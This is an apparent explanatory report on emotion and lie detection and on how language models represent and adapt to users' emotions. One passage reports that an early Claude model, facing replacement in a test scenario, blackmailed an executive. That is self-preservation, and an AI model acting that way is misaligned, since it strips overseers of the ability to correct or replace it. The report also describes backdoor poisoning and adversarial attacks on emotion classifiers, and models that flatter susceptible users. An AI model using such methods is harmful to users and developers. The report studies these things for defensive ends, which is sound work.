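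Most developers therefore claim only to detect stress and leave the examiner to judge whether it comes from lying. That judgement is the weakest step, because an innocent person under arrest has plenty of reasons to be tense and a practised liar may be relaxed. Earlier laboratory studies had found that such programs could detect changes in the voice under stress, but according to Damphousse and colleagues, no published study had shown that they could distinguish the stress of lying from any other kind.

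The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, or CVSA, draws a chart for each answer. A truthful answer is supposed to produce a pointed shape, and a deceptive answer a flat-topped one. The examiner mixes the relevant questions with harmless ones and, for comparison, asks the person to lie about something trivial, such as whether they have ever driven too fast.

Layered Voice Analysis, or LVA, is closer to an emotion classifier. Besides deception, it can report uncertainty, anxiety and sexual arousal. Its makers said it applied 8,000 algorithms to 129 voice frequencies, but they had not released the method for scientific review. They also advertised a success rate of nearly 100% when experts used it, without studies to support the claim.

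### The jail test

Laboratory experiments on lying are flawed because the participants risk nothing. In February and March 2006, Damphousse and colleagues interviewed 319 men in the Oklahoma County Jail who had been arrested within the previous day. They asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours. A urine test afterwards showed who had lied. The vendors of both programs approved the questions, and the researchers completed each vendor's week-long training.

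The table gives averages across the five drugs.

| Program | Lies flagged as deceptive | Truthful answers flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| LVA | 21.4% | 4.8% |
| Both together | 15.0% | 8.5% |

CVSA flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. LVA caught between 8% and 13% of the lies about three of the five drugs. Its average across all five looks better because it gives equal weight to opiates and PCP, which hardly anyone lied about. LVA caught one of three lies about opiates and two of five about PCP.

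In the same data, the two programs still classified 84.7% of answers correctly on average, because most answers were true and the programs seldom flagged anything. A vendor could quote that figure to make the programs look accurate. For opiates, however, LVA was right 96% of the time, while a program that called every answer truthful would have been right about 98%.

Examiners' inexperience doesn't explain the failure, because the companies' own experts also missed most lies. The LVA experts caught 4.4% of all lies. The CVSA expert caught 19.4%, but also flagged 26.9% of truthful answers and declined to judge about half of the charts because of a technical fault in the signal. Experts and researchers reading the same output also agreed poorly about which answers were deceptive, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.52, where Damphousse and colleagues had expected at least 0.80.

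A urine test can miss drug use, particularly near the end of a 30-day period, so a few answers may be mislabelled as lies or truths. The results apply only to short answers about drugs and to the versions of the software on sale in 2006.

### Whether people lied less because of the device

During the study, the men seemed unusually honest to the interviewers, who suspected that the laptop was the reason. People answer more truthfully when they believe that someone can check, which psychologists call the bogus pipeline effect.

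Damphousse and colleagues compared their results with a 2003 survey from the same jail, which asked about drug use and ended with a urine test but involved no voice analysis. Of the 122 men who tested positive for a drug in the survey, 40% had denied using any. In the voice study, only 14% of the 215 who tested positive had denied it, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

Something other than the device might explain the drop in lying. The men weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, which took place more than two years apart. The earlier interview lasted about 20 minutes instead of five, and took place in a hallway instead of a room next to the booking area. The share who lied fell from 33% to 11% among marijuana users, but only from 52% to 46% among cocaine users. The device may have led people to admit the drug use they were least worried about admitting.

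If the supposed lie detector did deter lies, it also made the accuracy test harder, because the men who still lied may have been the most confident liars, and perhaps the least stressed. This doesn't excuse the programs' errors, because police would also be using them on people who lie despite the detector.

An effect like this depends on people believing in the device, so an empty box would work just as well. In a note to *Voice Stress Analysis*, Damphousse's summary of the study for the journal of the US National Institute of Justice, an editor asks whether the effect would fade as people learned how inaccurate the programs were. Belief in the device can also do harm. Damphousse and colleagues describe cases in which suspects appear to have confessed to crimes they had not committed because they trusted the software and reasoned that they must have forgotten the crimes.

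An operator who tells users that a system detects emotion may change their behaviour in the same way. Some might be franker and others might guard their voices. The jail study can't show which response to expect, because it measured only whether people told the truth.

### Human lie detectors

People are also poor at this task. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

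Those two figures show a bias towards believing statements, much like the one in the radio experiments. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the judges would have called 57% of statements true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) discusses this bias and the common use of equal numbers of lies and truths in these studies. Lies may be rarer outside the laboratory. If one statement in ten were a lie and judges assessed lies and truths as accurately as before, their overall accuracy would rise to about 60%, but only 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies.

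The jail programs flagged far fewer statements as lies than unaided people did, so comparing raw accuracy is misleading. A fairer measure is the difference between the percentage of lies flagged and the percentage of truths flagged. For unaided people the difference is 8 percentage points (47% of lies against 39% of truths), and for the two programs together it is 6.5 (15% against 8.5%). The settings differ too much for a precise ranking, but nothing here suggests that the software detected something people miss.

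A modern neural network wouldn't have to rely on the tremor theory, because its developers could train it on recordings of known lies to detect whatever cues work. They would still need recordings in which someone has established the truth and the speaker had something to lose. Actors told to lie can't provide those, and a network trained on their recordings would have the same problem as an emotion classifier trained on performances.

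### Small changes to a recording

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a particular model fail. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The emotion task used four categories from IEMOCAP.

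They assumed a strong attacker, who knows every part of the model, including its defences, and can edit the digital recording before the model receives it. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. The added sound may have at most a thousandth of the energy of the speech. The attacker designs this sound to cause a mistake, whereas random noise that faint would do little harm.

| Encoder | No defence: normal recordings | No defence: altered recordings | With defence: normal recordings | With defence: altered recordings |
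|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% | 0.9% | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| WavLM | 71.2% | 1.3% | 67.7% | 34.0% |

Without a defence, the classifiers were wrong about the attacked recordings almost every time. The scoring for altered recordings is strict, because a recording counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under each of four different attacks. Against a single attack designed to be harder to hear, the defended wav2vec 2.0 classifier was right 45.8% of the time.

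The defence relies on a geometric fact. The classifier divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one for each emotion, and an attack moves a recording's vector. The answer cannot change if

distance the attack moves the vector < distance from the vector to the nearest boundary

If a recording's vector is 5 units from the boundary between "sad" and "neutral", an attack that moves it by 4 units must fail, while one that moves it by 6 may succeed. Mousavi and colleagues first retrain the encoder so that altering the audio moves its vectors less in every layer, instead of only the last. Then they adjust the classifier to place its boundaries farther from the training examples. They retrain the encoder once, before anyone decides what it will be used for, and adjusting the classifier requires no altered recordings.

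The defence lowers accuracy on normal recordings by about 3.5 points. A more compute-intensive defence, which retrains the whole wav2vec 2.0 model on altered emotional speech, reached 38.7% accuracy under attack and 62.6% on normal recordings.

These recoveries are smaller than they look. With four equally common emotions, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right 25% of the time under any attack, and somewhat more often if neutral clips were more common than the others. The defended classifiers, at 30% to 34%, are therefore only a little more useful under attack than one that ignores the recording. Accuracy at recognising spoken keywords recovered much more, to between 67% and 72%. Emotion classifiers start with lower accuracy, and their categories are probably closer together.

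The risk depends on who can alter the audio. A caller can't easily make a precise digital change, and Mousavi and colleagues did not test attacks played through a loudspeaker. A service that accepts uploaded files is more exposed. Keeping the classifier secret may not prevent attacks, because many products use the same public encoders, and Mousavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made for one speech model also worked on others.

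### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison the training data, tampering with the recordings so that the finished model has a hidden fault. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) studies one form of this, called a backdoor. The attacker adds a short, quiet piece of synthetic speech, the trigger, to some of the training clips and labels those clips "angry". The model should then behave normally on recordings without the trigger and label any recording that contains it "angry", whatever the speaker's tone.

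This attacker controls some of the training clips and their labels, but not how the developers design or train the model. The researchers tried the attack on four encoders and four corpora. Accuracy on normal recordings averaged 87.0% without poisoning and 84.6% when up to 60% of the training clips were poisoned. A developer who tested only normal recordings could easily miss this drop, although in the worst case accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.6%.

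The table shows how often the poisoned models classified recordings with the trigger as angry. Some of these recordings were angry to begin with, so even a perfect classifier without a backdoor would classify some as angry. The third column estimates how often it would do so, assuming that all emotions in a corpus are equally common.

| Corpus | Emotions | "Success" without a backdoor | Success with 60% of clips poisoned |
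|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 3 | 33% | 88–100% |
| CaFE (French) | 7 | 14% | 62–88% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 10 | 10% | 66–88% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 6 | 17% | 38–56% |

The trigger works, but the attack is less stealthy than Huang and colleagues claim. Their abstract calls the poisoning levels low, but 60% isn't low. On the English corpus, two of the encoders needed 40% to 50% poisoning to reach a success rate of about 80%. If someone relabels 60% of a dataset as "angry", a developer who counts the labels will notice. At 10%, the lowest level in the study, the change would be easier to miss, but the backdoor was also weaker.

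Another published result conflicts with the idea that the trigger reliably produces "angry". With wav2vec 2.0 on the French corpus, the poisoned model correctly labeled only 2.0% of recordings with the trigger, averaged over the seven emotions. If the trigger had always produced "angry", every angry recording would have been labeled correctly, and the average would have been at least about 14%. In this case, the trigger seems to have disrupted the model's labels more than it shifted them toward "angry".

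Huang and colleagues tested no defences, but the way a corpus is labelled can offer some protection. Listeners label the clips in MSP-Podcast, so someone who slipped in altered audio could not choose its label and would have to tamper with the files after the rating. A developer who downloads a labelled dataset from an unknown source, or buys synthetic speech with labels attached, lacks this protection. Checking a random sample of the labels by ear would catch poisoning on the scale of this study, because the listener would keep hearing cheerful or neutral clips marked "angry".

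### Removing emotion to protect privacy

A speaker may want to alter her voice so that a service can't infer how she feels. Voice conversion software re-creates a recording in a different voice while keeping the words. CO-VADA used it to vary training recordings, but a similar program could in principle flatten pitch and even out loudness and tempo. If it ran on the user's phone, the operator would receive the request with very little of the tone.

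Changing who seems to be speaking isn't enough to hide emotion, because a converted voice can keep the original rhythm and melody. The program has to alter the emotional cues in the voice, but it can't remove those in the words, so "I can't take this any more" still suggests distress when spoken in a monotone. A classifier may also mistake the flattened voice for a sad one, which hides the user's real feelings but could lead to the wrong reply.

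Transcribing the speech on the phone and sending only the text removes the tone completely. Voice conversion is more useful when someone has to hear the recording or the service needs the audio for another purpose. To test it, developers should measure whether listeners still understand the words and how well a classifier recognises emotion after retraining on converted speech. A classifier trained only on ordinary voices may fail because converted voices are unfamiliar, even though the emotional cues are still there.

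## How a language model represents a user's emotion and adapts its reply

A language model can infer a good deal about how a user feels from her words alone. Researchers use the term "user model" for whatever a system represents about its user. Some of it may be explicit, such as a saved note, "user is angry". The rest is in the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, which neither the user nor the operator normally sees.

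### Looking for a hidden user model

Researchers test whether the activations contain information about the user by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function.

If the probe can distinguish angry users from calm ones, the activations contain information about anger. But the model may not use that information when it replies, and the probe may have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany anger, such as short sentences.

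Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the reply changes, which they call steering:

x′ = x + N × v

Here x is the list of activations, v is a direction, such as the one from "calm" to "angry", and N is how far to push x along v. If pushing towards "angry" makes the model apologise to someone who has only said hello, that direction can influence replies.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, took both steps with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They studied the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, not emotion. They found no suitable real conversations with these labels, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations covering each type of user. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", after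 the user's last message and trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. Those conversations were also written by language models, so accuracy on real users may be much lower.

A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message, was slightly less accurate (91% to 96%) but better for steering the model's replies. The researchers steered the model in opposite directions on 30 questions for each characteristic, then asked GPT-4 which reply was meant for which kind of user. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time with the second set and 80% to 93% with the first.

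A wrong guess about a user can change the facts a chatbot gives as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion inside a deployed assistant is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, each about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not contain the word or a direct synonym, so they had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and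 circumstances.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each one, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not yet be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = average activation in stories about e − average activation across all emotions

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common. The team also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflected something other than emotion.

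The direction along which the resulting vectors differ most correlates with people's ratings of valence (0.81 over 45 emotions), and another direction correlates with their ratings of activation, or excitement (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even simple representations of the emotion words might have a similar structure.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional language. The "sad" vector activates when a user says their dog died that morning and asks what to do with the dog's things, even though the message doesn't use the word "sad". In another test, a user says she feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active when she reports taking 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than when she reports 1,000 mg in an otherwise identical message.

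The most active vector reflects the danger this user is in, but she isn't terrified. An operator who logged that vector as her emotion would record the opposite of what she said.

Other researchers have found similar structures in open models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared emotion directions derived from artificial sentences with those from human writing, which included Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average cosine similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular), so an emotion has much the same direction in very different texts. But linear probes correctly named the emotion of individual texts only 39% to 47% of the time on average. An emotion's direction is easier to detect by averaging over many texts than from a single text.

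### Keeping the user's emotion apart from the reply's

An assistant should not usually share its user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who had just put all her retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured how active the emotion vectors were at the end of the message and again at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The second measurement predicted the emotional content of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59). The "loving" vector became more active at the marker for all eight messages.

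These vectors are "local", meaning they track the emotion most relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. This is often the user's emotion during the user's message and the assistant's during the reply. To test whether the model also represents the user's emotion while it writes the reply, the researchers generated dialogues in which they randomly assigned separate emotions to the human and the assistant, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then computed vectors for each party's emotion, both during that party's own turns and during the other's.

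The vectors for the present speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. The two groups of vectors were almost perpendicular to each other, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers renamed the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to represent the emotions of "the present speaker" and "the other speaker", with no representation specific to the user. When the model answers an angry customer calmly, a developer who reads only the present-speaker vectors will see calm and miss the anger.

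Steering the model with the two groups of vectors produced different replies to the greeting "Hi, Claude". With the present-speaker vector for fear, the model wrote like a frightened person who didn't know whom to tell. With the other-speaker vector for fear, it told the user she was safe. The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology, and the one for nervousness produced reassurance.

Some results were less clear. The other-speaker vector for surprise made the model welcome the user to a luxury car dealership, and the one for calm made it ramble about people who were "just friends". The paper prints only one reply for each emotion, so it is hard to tell how typical these replies are. Steering a greeting shows only that the vectors can produce an apology or reassurance. To find out whether ordinary replies depend on them, researchers would have to remove the anger vector while the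 model answers an angry user and check whether it still apologizes.

Some of the learned reactions may be unhelpful. The vector for another speaker's anger is closest to the vectors for the present speaker being sorry, guilty and docile. The vector for another speaker's nervousness is closest to those for the present speaker being impatient, grumpy and irritated, and a reply in that tone could make a nervous user feel worse. Claude wrote the dialogues, so these pairings may partly reflect its writing habits.

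The team also looked for a signal that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when it wasn't relevant to the current sentence. A probe for 15 emotions seemed to find one. It identified the correct emotion 71% of the time when speakers showed it, 76% when they hid it and 39% when they talked about something neutral, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. High accuracy on such dialogues therefore may not show that a probe can detect users' hidden feelings in real conversations.

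A related set of vectors does respond when people deny an emotion. These vectors become active when someone whose circumstances would anger most people says "I am not angry" or "it's okay", and "Fine, do it your way" might activate them too. But they detect only that anger would be expected and is absent from the words, so a person who really doesn't mind would produce the same signal as one who is hiding her anger.

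### Representing an emotion and having one

A vector for the user's anger records that emotion in the way a medical chart records a patient's pain. It helps the model predict and produce text, but it isn't evidence for or against the model having feelings of its own.

The vectors active during the assistant's own turns are more easily mistaken for feelings, because they affect what the assistant does. In one fictional scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It did so 22% of the time, and 72% when the researchers steered it slightly towards "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), says that none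 of this shows whether the model feels anything.

The study gives some reason not to interpret the vectors as the assistant's private feelings, because the same vectors represent the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, and they don't persist as a human mood does. The experiments weren't designed to test whether a language model could have experiences. When an assistant writes "I'm sorry you're having a hard day", a user can take it as a response to what she wrote, but not as evidence that the assistant feels sympathy.

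### When to adapt and when to ask

Suppose a system has inferred that a user is frustrated and could shorten its replies in response. If the inference is right, she benefits by an amount b. If it is wrong, the change costs her c, perhaps because she wanted the detail. With a probability p of being right, the expected benefit of adapting is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when

p > c / (b + c)

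If a mistake does twice as much harm as a correct adaptation does good (b = 1 and c = 2), the system should adapt only when p is above about 0.67. With b still 1, a low-risk change, such as a slightly gentler opening, might have a c of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.20. A change that could do serious harm if mistaken, with a c of 9, has a threshold of 0.90. A single confidence threshold for everything an assistant does will therefore make it too cautious about low-risk changes or too willing to make risky ones.

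The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. If it is right only half the time at that probability, the formula gives an average benefit of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per adaptation, but users actually lose an average of 0.5. Some speech classifiers are overconfident in this way, as the log loss of emotion2vec+ large showed.

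Calibration can also fail after deployment. In the previous section's invented call centre, hidden and feigned anger cut the share of flagged callers who were angry from 75%, above the 0.67 threshold, to 45%, below it. An operator has to recheck the probabilities on recent conversations, especially after users learn what the system does.

A language model's activations may help produce calibrated probabilities for its emotion labels. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to assign one of 28 labels to Reddit comments. The models were right 14% to 21% of the time. Their activations for mislabelled comments tended to lie near the boundary between the chosen emotion and the correct one, while those for correctly labelled comments lay farther from such boundaries. The researchers converted these distances into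 a probability that the label was right.

They then measured the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by stated probability and compares each group's average probability with the share that were right:

calibration error = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |share right in group k − average probability in group k|

Here n_k is the number of predictions in group k and n is the total. The errors were about 0.01, which is very good. So a model that is usually wrong can still give an operator useful probabilities, though most will be too low to act on.

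Calibration alone isn't enough, since a system that gave every comment the same probability, equal to its overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated. For one model, Gemma 2, Choi and Weber's method predicted whether a label was right with 77.6% accuracy, somewhat better than the 69.4% from always answering "wrong". But for a mislabelled comment, the test compared the model's answer with the correct label, which a deployed system wouldn't know. The labels came from readers, so the probabilities refer to the emotion readers perceived, not the emotion the writer felt.

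Asking the user is often better than either adapting or doing nothing. Suppose a question costs her a, for the interruption, and she answers truthfully. The system then adapts only if its guess was right, so the expected benefit is p × b − a. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above a/b, and beats adapting when p is below 1 − a/c. With b = 1, c = 2 and a = 0.2, asking is best between 0.20 and 0.90:

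| Probability that the guess is right | Adapt | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 |

At 0.75, adapting would bring some benefit, but asking the user would bring more than twice as much. The advantage of asking shrinks if the assistant keeps doing it, because each interruption is more annoying than the last, or if users answer out of politeness. For trivial adaptations, asking is worse than making a mistake.

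The assistant can ask what the user wants without mentioning her feelings. If she seems frustrated, it can ask, "Would you like the short version?" In the example of the colleague's promotion, it could ask whether she wants help with a message to Sam or wants to talk about the job. That question works whether she is happy, disappointed or relieved. Signs of a possible crisis need a different approach, which the next section discusses.

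### Warmth and factual errors

A frustrated customer may want fewer pleasantries, and a grieving one may not take in a long list of instructions, so adapting replies to emotion could help users. Evidence that users end up better off is harder to find. Sofroniew and colleagues measured what a model wrote but not how it affected readers. Many people use companion apps, but that doesn't show that the apps help them. A convincing test would randomly assign users to an adaptive assistant or an ordinary one, then compare whether they solved their problem and how they felt a week later.

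In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations with language models and rewrote the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on these pairs: two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. They then compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

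The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than this average.)

The researchers next added to each question a sentence in which the user described an emotion, her relationship with the assistant, or how much the answer mattered.

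| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

When users said they were sad, the warm models gave about 119 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the original models did, compared with 68 more when users gave only the question. Anger and happiness didn't detectably change this gap. Sadness may matter most because the models learned from human writing, and people are least willing to contradict a friend who is sad, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

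Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. Two of the models were also trained on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, and their error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 7.0 points. Instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, also caused errors, though less consistently.

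Users stated their emotions to these models, so the models didn't have to infer them from a voice or an ambiguous message. Training had also made the models warmer with everyone, not just with users who expressed a particular emotion. An assistant that becomes warmer when it infers sadness could make the same mistakes, sometimes with users who aren't sad.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different method. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, while steering it away from those emotions made it harsher. In one example, a user was frightened because she believed her paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions, and suggested painting something specific and sealing it with a witness. It encouraged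 the belief when steered towards "loving", and still rejected it, but more bluntly, when steered away.

The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained date from 2024, and newer ones may handle warmth better. But training, instructions and steering all produced the effect, so an operator should check for it. Telling a model to change only its style may not be enough, because the replies used for warmth training were supposed to keep the original content and the models still became less accurate. It is safer to settle the factual answer first, adapt its wording, and then check that no claim or warning has disappeared.

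### Susceptible users and companion apps

Developers often train language models on user feedback, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on people's preferences can put satisfaction ahead of truth. This could get worse if the model forms a representation of each user. Suppose 95% of users rate an honest reply 4 out of 5 and a flattering one 3, while the other 5%, who are unusually susceptible to flattery, rate an honest reply 2 and a flattering one 5. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it gets a higher average rating by giving everyone honest replies than by flattering everyone, but if it can, it gets the highest rating by flattering only the susceptible users.

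| How the model behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3.90 |
| Flatters everyone | 3.10 |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 4.05 |

Training favours the third model if it can detect which users are susceptible to flattery. It can use any cue that predicts a high rating for flattery, which could include loneliness or distress but doesn't have to be an emotion. An operator who reads 100 random conversations will find about 95 honest ones and may conclude that the model is fine. To catch the problem, the operator has to test separately with users, real or simulated, who seem lonely, distressed or eager for agreement.

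Some evidence suggests that models treat users differently according to who they seem to be. Chen and colleagues cite research in which chatbots guessed what people wanted to hear from their politics or background and told them that, and gave worse answers to those who seemed less educated.

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship or romance, raise a further conflict because what benefits the operator may harm the user. Suppose an app that earns more from long conversations replies to "I have to go now" with "Already? I'll be lonely without you." It can do this by recognising a goodbye, without inferring any emotion, because the reply relies on the guilt that most people would feel. A ban on inferring emotion therefore wouldn't prevent the reply, though inference could make it more effective by picking out the users most likely to stay.

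The adaptation threshold doesn't prevent it either if the operator measures the benefit b and the cost c by its own income. An appeal that earns the operator 1 when it works and loses 0.1 when it fails meets the threshold whenever its chance of success is above 0.09, even if the user needs to sleep. The threshold protects users only when b and c are benefits and costs to them.

Developers can instead train a companionable assistant to point a lonely user back towards other people, although the evidence here is only one example. Sofroniew and colleagues gave two versions of Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people because the assistant understood her better. The version that had not yet been trained as an assistant expressed concern, but also spoke of "our special connection". The finished version said more directly that cutting off family was a warning sign.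 The user had described her isolation, so neither version had to infer it.

### Limiting what the system receives, infers and does

An operator can prevent an assistant from reacting to tone of voice by giving it only a transcript. But the model can still infer sadness from a message about a dog's death, or be more likely to agree with a user who writes that she is sad, as in the warmth study, where every question was text. Using only transcripts therefore does much more to protect the privacy of the user's voice than to prevent sycophancy.

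Showing users what a chatbot infers about them lets them correct mistakes that the operator would never notice. TalkTuner, a dashboard built by Chen and colleagues, displayed the chatbot's current guess about each user characteristic beside the conversation, with a percentage for its confidence. Users could set a characteristic to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot would then rewrite its answer. The 19 people who tried it liked seeing the guesses, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. Most of them worked or studied in science or technology, so other users might find the display less useful or more unsettling.

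A dashboard for emotion would be harder to build than one for age, which stays the same during a conversation. The emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 can change within a sentence and may reflect a danger, a quotation or the assistant's own tone, so the display would flicker and often show something other than the user's emotion. The displayed value also may not be the one that drives the reply, as the two sets of probes in the dashboard study illustrate. An operator that rents a closed model usually has no access to the activations that the dashboard would need.

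Explicit notes are a more practical place to start. If an assistant saves "user is angry about the refund", it can show the user the note, let them edit or delete it, and let it expire after the conversation. These controls would also reduce the errors that researchers saw accumulate when a model relied on its own earlier guesses, but they wouldn't reveal guesses that the model never writes down.

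Removing the emotional information from the model's activations sounds more thorough. For a vector v of length 1, the calculation is

x′ = x − (x·v) × v

which leaves the activations with no component in that direction. But Sonnet 4.5 has separate vectors for the present speaker's emotion, the other speaker's and emotions that someone denies, so removing one may leave the same information elsewhere. Removing all of them could also stop the model from responding to a frightened user, or to the overdose in the Tylenol example. Sofroniew and colleagues warn of a related danger in training: a model that learns not to express emotion may only learn to conceal the representations, which would make its behaviour harder to monitor.

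Limiting what the assistant may do with an inference is more realistic. An operator can allow it to shorten a reply, soften the wording or offer a human agent, and forbid it to change facts, prices or warnings, store the emotion, or use the emotion to prolong a conversation. The operator can check the rule on facts with Ibrahim and colleagues' method, by asking the assistant several hundred questions with known answers, with and without a sentence saying the user is sad, and comparing the error rates. For a voice assistant, asking the same questions in sad and neutral recordings would show whether an inferred emotion has the same effect as a stated one.

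## Detecting distress: false alarms and legal limits

An operator that bars its assistant from acting on inferred sadness will usually still want it to respond when users may be about to harm themselves. Crisis detection overlaps with emotion recognition, but its purpose is to detect danger. A stated plan is better evidence of danger than a gloomy tone, because someone who has decided on suicide may write calmly, and someone crying over a lost football match may be safe.

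### What a chat service looks for

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, to three kinds of sensitive conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those with signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and those in which the user seems to depend on the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations. The signs can be explicit, such as a statement of intent, or indirect, and several weak signs can add up over a conversation.

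A detector typically scores a message or conversation, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds and trying to make the safeguards work across chats, so that a user who expresses suicidal intent and later opens a new chat still gets a suitable reply. This requires keeping some record of the first chat.

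When signs of distress are flagged, ChatGPT may suggest a crisis helpline or encourage the user to contact a professional, a friend or a relative. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also begun passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI says these models follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

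OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show how rare the signs are:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people, and 0.07% is about 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

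OpenAI's other results mostly concern the quality of the replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated test found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies to such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on what was undesirable between 71% and 77% of the time across the three kinds of conversation.

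These tests provide little information about false alarms. A model could respond well to every suicidal user and still send helpline numbers to thousands of people who were discussing a novel. OpenAI did not publish its detector's precision or recall with these results, although it explained that achieving useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity and specificity measure a detector's performance independently of how common the danger is. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people in danger whom the detector flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

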